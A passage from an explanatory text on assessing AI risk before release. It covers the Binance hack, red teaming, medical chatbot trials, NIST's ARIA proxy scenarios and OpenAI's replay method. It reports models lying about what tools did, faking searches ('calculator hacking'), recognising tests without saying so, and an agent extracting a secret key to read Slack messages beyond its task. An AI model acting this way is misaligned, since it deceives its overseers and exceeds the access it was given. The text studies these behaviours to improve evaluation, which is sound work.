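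More recent figures are consistent with this. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) cites Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting impostors, as saying that North Koreans made up one in 343 job applicants among its customers last year and one in 47 this year. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) links AI-assisted deception and scanning for weaknesses to thefts of more than $600 million. Both are weak evidence of how common such attacks are, because Pindrop's customers probably aren't typical employers and the OECD entry is an AI-written summary of news coverage. Developers' reports leave out whatever the developers failed to detect. These sources are enough to justify adding a misuse case, but not to estimate its frequency.

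### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the tools they used was the company's own AI. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denied. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence from Binance's incident report:

- **June.** An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's job and colleagues.
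- **September.** Someone posing as a project director at a company that didn't exist contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
- **20 October.** The attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
- **29 October.** They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers, and started emptying the wallets.

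One reading is that AI mattered mainly because the victim had an internal AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this tool was the only new element. He says the other steps used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and an overly broad permission, and didn't require a model.

The other reading is that the attackers also used AI. Experts cited in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) think the hackers may have used it to research targets and deceive employees. To win the engineer's trust, the attackers shared a social media account with personal photos and videos, and Binance called the deception more advanced than earlier attempts. Landymore wonders in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) whether AI had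 produced the pictures, but nobody has confirmed this. Sabin reports that the money moved in about 20 minutes, too fast for a person to have approved each transfer. That is evidence of automation, but an ordinary script could have automated the transfers.

Both readings could be true. The first has better support because Binance itself reported the use of its tool, but public accounts don't explain what the tool did or whether the attackers needed it. The second is plausible but still a guess.

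For a threat model, what an intruder could do with an AI system matters more than how the system helps defenders. The OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) describes more than 100 AI models that the company used to protect its customers. A company that thinks of AI only as a defence may never consider how an intruder could use it. MITRE warned in a late 2025 ATLAS entry that agents are attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users.

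The retailer's table has the same gap. It defines insiders as employees who turn dishonest, but an outsider who controls an honest employee's laptop has that employee's access. If staff have an assistant that can search customers' orders or change the refund agent's instructions, the retailer needs a misuse case for such an outsider.

Segal also points out that an employee who ran a test from a fake employer has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would mean admitting to a job search. A company can easily fix this by promising in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

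### How much misuse to plan for

People disagree about how much misuse a developer should foresee. Miller and colleagues argue that, at least for software that learns from the public, ignorance of how a program will behave is no excuse for releasing it, and that buyers and deployers share the responsibility. Peter Lee defended Microsoft by saying that companies have to learn from mistakes, which implies a narrower duty. Segal is also sceptical that misuse can be predicted, at least in the case of fake job interviews, because real coding tests also ask people to download and run unfamiliar software.

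Almost any misuse is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough, so the demanding view does little to help decide where to spend money. A workable rule for the retailer is to plan for any kind of misuse that someone has already carried out on a similar system, or that pays well and takes no rare skill. This rule clearly covers faked photos of damage.

Some measures protect against attacks that nobody foresaw. For example, capping the refund agent's total payouts at $100,000 a day limits the loss from such attacks. Running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, as Segal advises, also protects people who don't notice anything wrong.

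#### The cost to honest users

Guarding against misuse can easily do more harm than the misuse itself. Suppose 1% of the agent's 50,000 daily conversations are fraudulent, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 450 fraudsters and 2,475 honest customers, so about 85% of the people it flags are honest. If the agent refuses everyone flagged, each day the retailer saves at most $90,000 and mistreats nearly 2,500 customers.

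Ju and colleagues had the same problem with training data. In the test where half the users were trolls, only 54% of the messages that the best method removed were troll messages. Losing good training data is tolerable, since no user notices. Refusing an honest person's claim is much worse, so the retailer shouldn't use a filter with that error rate to decide refunds.

Sending flagged claims to staff is fairer but expensive. At three minutes each, reviewing 2,925 claims a day would take about 146 hours, which is the work of roughly 20 full-time employees. Miller and colleagues suggest that a system like Tay could weigh the credibility of the people who write to it. For refunds, this would favour regular customers over new ones, who have no record. A crude measure of credibility might also count against people who write in a second language.

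The retailer should start with defences that few honest customers will notice or mind, such as sending refunds to the original card and having the payment system reject duplicates. Customers also won't notice a daily cap until the agent reaches it, and further claims should then go to staff instead of being refused. The retailer can then use the filter only for the remaining risky claims, such as those for expensive items with no proof of return, and let anyone flagged send more evidence to a person.

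## Trials with testers and ordinary users

A list of failures and misuse cases is guesswork until someone tries the system. In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make the system fail, while in a *field trial*, real or realistic users do their own tasks with it. An assessor needs both, because someone trying to break a chatbot behaves very differently from someone who wants an answer.

### Red teaming a whole system

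Testers can red-team a model by sending it prompts directly and looking for bad replies, or red-team the whole system by using it as a customer or employee would, with its tools, filters and data in place, and looking for harm. The system may prove safer than the model alone if a filter stops a bad reply before anyone sees it, or more dangerous if an innocent-looking reply sets off a tool that deletes a file.

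In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how a Microsoft team red-teams AI products. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It starts with a harm that could happen where people use the product, then works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The team records the system, the weakness, the method, the impact and the *actor*, the kind of person the testers are imitating.

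The actor may be a scammer, or an ordinary user who stumbles on a fault. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident, and they criticise AI safety research for mostly assuming an attacker.

In one case, the team tested an application that used AI to process videos. An outdated video component allowed a malicious file to reach the company's internal resources. The flaw was outside the AI model, so no test of the model would have found it. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

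#### Testers and their access

The choice of testers depends on whom they have to imitate and which answers they have to judge. Microsoft's team found that a language model can reliably spot hate speech, but only specialists can accurately judge answers about medicine or cybersecurity. In another case, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as distressed users, such as someone who had lost a loved one. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines on which replies are risky, since testers may not recognise them unaided.

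Singapore AISI recommends giving testers the same access as users, with the same tools, memory and filters, in a copy that can't affect live systems. Some testers should probably also be able to read the system's hidden instructions. An attacker may have months to work these out, and reading them helps a tester with one week make up for having less time.

#### Scoring what they find

One bad reply shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias by writing prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender. The team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Repetition also helps testers find rare failures. If a prompt causes a failure 2% of the time, a tester who runs it 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one.

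When a failure is unacceptable however rarely it occurs, Singapore AISI advises fixing the system and retesting until the failure stops. For other failures, evaluators can compare the failure rate with that of the previous version or of people doing the same job. They should also check an agent's reports of its actions against what it actually did.

Developers can easily oversell red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found it unclear what the term covers. They argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company's claim to have red-teamed its product means little unless the company also reports who the testers were, what access they had and what it fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many serious flaws their operations found or how many the product teams fixed.

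Trial results sometimes go unpublished. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, this happened after an October 2024 event run with the US standards institute NIST. About 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems there and found 139 new ways to break them.

That event shows how productive a small group of testers can be, but a crowd of users can put in more hours. Forty testers working two eight-hour days put in 640 hours, which ten thousand users would exceed if each spent four minutes on the system. Users can also keep going after a testing event would have ended, for as long as they enjoy it.

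### Estimating what remains unfound

Suppose that a team has recorded 200 findings and wants to know whether to continue. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a helpful estimate during their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The team sorts its findings into kinds and counts the kinds that it has seen exactly once:

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all findings

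If 30 kinds have turned up once, the chance is 30 / 200, or 15%.

This works because the next finding is in nearly the same position as one picked at random from the 200 and compared with the other 199. Of the 200 findings, 30 are the only ones of their kind, so the picked finding would be of a new kind 15% of the time.

The estimate is rough at this sample size. If another 15 kinds had turned up exactly twice, the 95% range would run from about 8% to 22%. The estimate also applies to findings, not conversations, so if one attempt in ten produces a finding, about 1.5% of attempts would reveal a new kind.

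How the team sorts and counts findings can distort the estimate. If every rewording counts as a separate kind, almost every kind will appear once and the estimate will approach 100%. It is sensible to count two findings as the same kind if the same fix would stop both. Repeated reports can lower the estimate. If one tester filed 50 extra copies of the same trick, removing them would raise the estimate to 30 / 150, or 20%. The formula also gives a spelling mistake the same weight as dangerous medical advice, so the team should do a separate calculation for severe findings.

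Most importantly, the estimate assumes that later users will resemble the testers. Microsoft might have calculated a reassuring figure from Tay's user studies, but it would not have covered users from 4chan. A team can partly check this assumption by testing with a different group. If the estimate is 15%, about three of the new group's first 20 findings should be of new kinds. If ten are, the estimate doesn't apply to this group, and it may not apply to customers either.

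### Where people and chatbots lose information

Bean and colleagues found in a trial of medical advice that cooperative users can also get bad results. When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition far more often than people using them did, and the trial's design makes it possible to see where the information was lost.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned adults in the UK to one of the three models or to a control group that had no model. Participants imagined themselves in up to two of the ten scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

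| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 90.8% to 99.2%, depending on the model |
| The model talks with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came from the conversation, because participants left out symptoms and the models sometimes misread what participants wrote. The second drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues found that the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance.

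Even without users, the models were less accurate at choosing a course of action. They were right 56.3% of the time, and their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The participants were acting, so nobody was frightened or in pain. A real patient might describe symptoms more fully because they can feel them, or less clearly because they are panicking. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones.

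#### What newer trials show

Newer models have replaced all three models in that trial. Two large trials by Google researchers suggest that better-designed chatbots can fix part of the problem, particularly the missing symptoms.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information with follow-up questions or a longer exchange. When users later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead.

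That supports Bean and colleagues' explanation of the first drop. It provides little evidence about the second drop, because Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's diagnosis, not what the user concluded from it. Only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and the researchers could not check those reports.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested whether a chatbot could help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. One version followed a structured plan, asking about the person's health, explaining what to expect and suggesting questions for the doctor. The control was the same model with minimal instructions. Afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% in the control group.

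Doctors who reviewed the conversations also preferred the structured version, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with users' ratings of the same conversations. A trial that only measures user satisfaction could therefore miss problems that a doctor would notice, while a doctor reviewing the conversation might not notice that the user came away confused.

Even expert users can be misled. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a trial in which 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with help from a model. The researchers included questions on which the model's answer or its citations were wrong, without telling the physicians. Including wrong advice is useful in trials of any advisory system, because when all the advice is correct, researchers cannot tell whether people who agree with it checked it or trusted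 it blindly.

#### Volunteers are not customers

People who agree to take part in a trial, and then finish it, may differ from those who will use the product. In Tan and colleagues' trial, the numbers fell at every step:

- 5,960 people agreed to take part, and the researchers assigned each to a chatbot.
- 1,656 started using it.
- 802 had a conversation that met the conditions for analysis. They held 866 such conversations.
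- Users answered the survey straight after 460 of these conversations.
- They answered the follow-up survey, two weeks later, for 95.

People who gave up in frustration are less likely to answer a survey, so the reported share of satisfied users is probably too high. The comparison between the two designs is more trustworthy because people abandoned both at similar rates, but it can't show whether either chatbot works better than a list of questions on paper.

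Researchers can check how well results from volunteers apply to other people by repeating the trial with a different group. Breda and colleagues repeated theirs with 1,509 members of a general US survey panel. The correct diagnosis was in the top five for 72.6% of the panel, compared with 77.7% of Fitbit users, even though the panel had a different mix of illnesses. This is encouraging, but the panel members were also volunteers.

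Trials with real patients also need someone who can step in. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports on a trial in which 98 patients in Boston talked to a chatbot before an appointment while doctors watched the conversations live. Supervision makes such a trial safer, but it also removes one danger the public would face, that of using the chatbot with nobody watching.

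*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses four conversations written by physicians as an earlier and cheaper test. Each begins with an incomplete, misspelled message that makes the problem sound harmless, and the danger emerges over later turns. The model has to ask the right questions before it can give good advice. Four conversations can reveal an obvious weakness, but they can't replace a trial with people, who will leave out details that the physicians didn't think to omit.

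### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests the same application at three levels. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes these as model testing to confirm what the application can do, red teaming to stress it, and field testing to study regular use. ARIA does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

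According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan meals around a person's dietary needs, or help plan a trip. Annotators judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers also answered questionnaires. The pilot's report, NIST (2025), gives example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk:

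| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, scored by annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, scored by users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each has a different application and task. Within a column, results can differ widely between levels. The travel planner had almost no risk in model testing but did worse with people, while the meal planner did much better with people than in model testing. Small samples may explain some of this, as NIST lists only three model-testing prompts for the TV guide and eight for the meal planner. Only data from real use could show which level measured the risk most accurately.

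Users also disagreed with annotators. They saw more risk in the TV guide but less in the travel and meal planners, perhaps because a traveller can't tell that a suggested bus doesn't exist until they try to catch it.

Judging the conversations was harder than the tasks suggest. An application broke its rules if it gave prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything. The annotators made 741 initial judgments about whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of these (15%) they couldn't tell. Since trained annotators can't always tell whether a chatbot has mishandled a spoiler, a company should expect more trouble with a vaguer rule, such as "don't give financial advice".

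The field tests also had limits. Participants were asked to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, and NIST describes the conditions as "pseudo-real world". Participants who weren't going to eat the meal had less reason to check whether it contained nuts.

### Proxy scenarios

ARIA's tasks seem trivial because they are *proxy scenarios*, harmless situations that stand in for ones too risky or expensive to reproduce. NIST uses TV spoilers to represent private, proprietary or dangerous information. Travel planning represents the risk that a model will confidently state something false, and meal planning represents risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.

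With a proxy, testers can attack the system as hard as they like, because a successful attack reveals how a series ends rather than leaking a real person's medical records. In *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, Waters gives another example, a benchmark that tests for knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction without asking for the hazardous details. Waters, who helped write NIST's evaluation plan, warns that a badly chosen proxy can lead developers to improve the wrong thing.

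In a good proxy task, a system fails for the same reason it would fail in the real situation. The travel task meets this standard best of the three, because a model that invents a ferry route is making the same kind of mistake as one that invents a court case. The spoiler task is weaker. Developers train models to protect personal data but probably not plot twists, so a system might give away a spoiler and still keep a medical record private. Attackers also have more to gain from a medical record than from a spoiler.

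The meal task is a poor proxy for bias because a meal planner fails when it ignores something the user has said about themselves, whereas a biased system often fails by assuming something the user never said.

An assessor can check a proxy on a small scale. A bank that tests whether its chatbot leaks spoilers, as a proxy for leaking customer records, could also fill an isolated copy of the chatbot with invented records and have testers try to extract them. If the versions of the chatbot that leak the most spoilers also leak the most records, the bank can use the spoiler task for routine tests. Otherwise it should keep using the invented records, which are a closer proxy and hardly more dangerous.

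### Slow effects

Most of these trials observed people for a single session, so they couldn't detect harm that builds up. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of psychological harm from over-reliance on chatbots, which comes from many interactions and not from any one reply. A reviewer could therefore read every message and find nothing wrong.

Longer studies tend to be small. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients who used language models during a month of medical visits. It reports on 25 people, and seven participants dropped out. A study of this size can show how habits develop, but it would almost certainly miss a rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, even a trial with 800 people would have a 45% chance of including no cases, however long it lasted.

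A developer can look for common effects that develop slowly by asking a few hundred trial participants to keep using the system for six months. Over-reliance is the easiest to measure. The researchers could tell participants at the start that some answers will contain harmless errors, then include a few each month and count how many participants catch. The warning would make people more careful, so they would catch more errors than they normally do. But if they caught eight errors in ten in the first month and only four in ten in the sixth, they would have started to trust the system too much.

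## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can take its users' past conversations and see how a new model would have replied, which gives it far more realistic test material than a trial can produce. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for this called Deployment Simulation. Its forecasts were mostly useful when the new model behaved very differently from the old one, but one was off by a factor of 21.

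### The five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
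4. For each listed kind, have another model (the grader) label every reply. The share of replies with the label is the forecast of how common the misbehaviour will be after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Few safety tests include anything like the last step, because a pass rate on invented prompts doesn't predict anything that someone could later count.

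The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to improve models with their data. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, so the forecasts could be less accurate for such questions.

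### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty. These are some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4, made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
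|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the method's best result, shown in the first row, lying about tools became three times as common and the forecast was almost exactly right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or about 7.

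#### Up or down?

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test on nine kinds of harmful content. The usual test is a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay got the direction of the change right in 12 of these cases, and the usual test did in 7. Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test could not show any change.

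The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the replay was right about trends 92% of the time. That figure covers only the 13 larger changes, of which the replay got 12 right. Over all 27 comparisons, the replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts were right in 16. The replay was right in 8 of the 14 smaller changes, about as good as chance.

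Small changes matter less, but before release a developer knows only how large a change the replay forecasts, not how large the real change will be. By the paper's rounded figures, the replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and 10 of those forecasts had the right direction. The sample is small and covers only one company's models, but it suggests that a developer should take a large forecast change seriously.

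#### No overall gain over the old rate

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that replay would predict better than this, and the data did not support it. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed a lot, but for only 3 of the other 9.

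The average depends heavily on a few common failures. Excluding made-up facts would have made it favour replay, while excluding lying about tools would have made replay look much worse. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether replay helps.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. These did not beat either the old rates or the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the results. The new forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006), but the team later found mistakes in the figures it had used for both comparisons. Correcting them weakened that result (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat it as confirmed.

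#### The forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the old rate of 11.0 would have been more accurate, with an error of a factor of 3.2.

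To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining differences had to come from the way OpenAI ran the replay. Those differences accounted for most of the largest errors. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, though new forecasts have yet to confirm this projection.

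### Searching for new kinds of failure

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI discovered it only after release. The researchers' automated search later found the behaviour in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. This shows an advantage of replay, because the old conversations contained no fake searches and someone writing tests by hand would probably not have thought of them.

This is still only one success, and the researchers already knew what the search should have found. Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the models studied, so a search that found it could easily miss one a hundred times rarer.

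For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out any with a prevalence above about 0.003%. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 examples, and there is a 0.5% chance that it contains fewer than 10. But the calculation assumes that the search detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times. A developer could test this by inventing 20 kinds of misbehaviour, hiding 10 examples of each among the replies and counting how many kinds the search finds.

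### Can a model tell that it is in a replay?

The researchers used GPT-5.2 itself as the detector. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of runs from six groups of standard evaluations. The usual signs of an evaluation were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people doing homework or trying out the chatbot.

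The team also looked for *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real replies and 0.08% of replayed ones. In the standard evaluations, it ranged from 0.8% to 76%.

These results show that a replayed conversation doesn't look like a test to GPT-5.2. This removes one reason for a model to behave differently, but it doesn't show that behaviour in a replay matches behaviour in use. The calculator-hacking forecast, for example, was badly wrong for a reason unrelated to test awareness. The detection test also replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, whereas in a real forecast the new model reads replies its predecessor wrote, which could be a clue that it is being tested.

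A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI described a test of whether its model o3 would falsify records. Between a late stage of training and release, metagaming fell from 55% of runs to 3%, and misbehaviour from 95% to under 1%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an analysis of the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos, which showed that the model was recognising tests and adjusting to them with no trace in its written reasoning.

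If a model recognises a replay, the forecast of its misbehaviour will probably be too low. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) summarises a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. According to Hobbhahn, models covertly misbehave more when researchers suppress their awareness of being tested and less when researchers increase it.

### Agents and simulated tools

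Replay is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the results of each tool call, and tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions.

To measure realism, a judge model saw the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge was guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator four aids:

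- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The original session also helps reproduce faults such as a service outage. Williams and colleagues consider these faults important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

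A score near 50% means this judge couldn't tell the difference, though a better judge might. Replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions through GPT-5.4 itself was a more direct check, and it produced about the same rates of misbehaviour as the real sessions.

#### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since used the method to help decide whether its models are safe to release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks through Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff counted severe actions, meaning ones that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra took 34 such actions and Sol took 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

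The replays were less convincing than before. The judge picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the 0.76% figure isn't a clean baseline. If each model held back from a severe action in just 1% of the tasks where it showed awareness, then without that restraint the totals would have been about 86 for Astra and 88 for Sol, and almost none of the improvement would remain.

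OpenAI responds that Astra still had about 57% fewer severe actions than Sol after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness. This is a good answer for awareness that a model writes down, but a weaker one for unspoken awareness, especially because OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

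In Apollo Research's more artificial tests, Astra said it was aware of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence in either direction. The replays are better evidence, because Astra showed this awareness much less often in them. But the near-perfect match that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 does not hold for Astra's coding work.

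### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published.

With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, the WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for such old data, but some forecasts were much less accurate. A range covering 95% of them would have to allow for errors of about a factor of 11 in either direction.

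Sheahan and Carroll found that errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The resulting ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating high-stakes test conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The rankings may agree because both mostly measure ordinary faults, such as making things up. This seems more likely than everyday chats revealing how a model will behave when the stakes are high, because WildChat contains few high-stakes situations.

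An OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. The order barely changed when the researchers repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The agreement with Anthropic's ranking is better evidence against favouritism.

### What old conversations leave out

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, so detecting rarer failures requires other methods. A smaller company with fewer conversations to replay can only detect more common failures. If it replays n conversations and sees no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is one in 3,300 for 10,000 conversations.

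Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them. For example, if a chatbot gains the ability to make payments, last month's conversations won't include requests to pay a bill.

Even for familiar requests, the replay stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But no person takes part in a replay, so it can't detect when people drop a chatbot's correct medical suggestions, as Bean and colleagues found they did.

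Graders also make mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 false cases per 100,000, more than the 3.7 per 100,000 measured for unsafe replies about self-harm in GPT-5.4. Checking the forecast after release may not expose this error, because the same grader labels the replies used for the forecast and the later measurement, so the two can agree and both be wrong.

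### Could replay have warned Microsoft about Tay?

In 2016, Microsoft had a large archive of conversations with XiaoIce. It could have translated some of them, or used public English tweets, and had Tay write the next reply. This would probably have exposed some of the offensive remarks that nobody dictated to Tay, since harmless questions, such as whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist, could prompt them.

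The "repeat after me" command would have been harder to find. Users of older English chatbots had apparently typed the phrase, so a large archive might have contained it. But if a user had asked the bot to repeat "I love you", a grader looking for hate would have passed the reply. Someone looking for new kinds of failure would have had to notice that Tay would post anything a stranger told it to.

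The estimated rate of abusive replies would have been the most misleading result, because it would have been based on conversations with people who mostly wanted to chat. Suppose a replay had found one abusive reply in 100,000, and red teamers posing as trolls had got abuse from Tay in one reply out of five. If trolls sent 1% of the messages after release, the real rate would be about 200 in 100,000, or 200 times the forecast.

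Microsoft couldn't have known in advance what share of messages would come from trolls, and that share could change within minutes of a post on 4chan. But Microsoft could have repeated the calculation for several shares. If trolls had sent 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the messages, Tay would have posted about 20, 190 or 1,900 abusive tweets out of its 96,000. Even 20 is too many for a public account with Microsoft's name on it.

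## Estimating the risk and deciding whether to launch

By the end of testing, the agent may, for example, have handled 3,000 refund claims without a wrongful payout. To decide whether to launch, the retailer has to use such results to estimate how many failures a day could still occur, including kinds too rare to have appeared in testing.

### What a clean result can rule out

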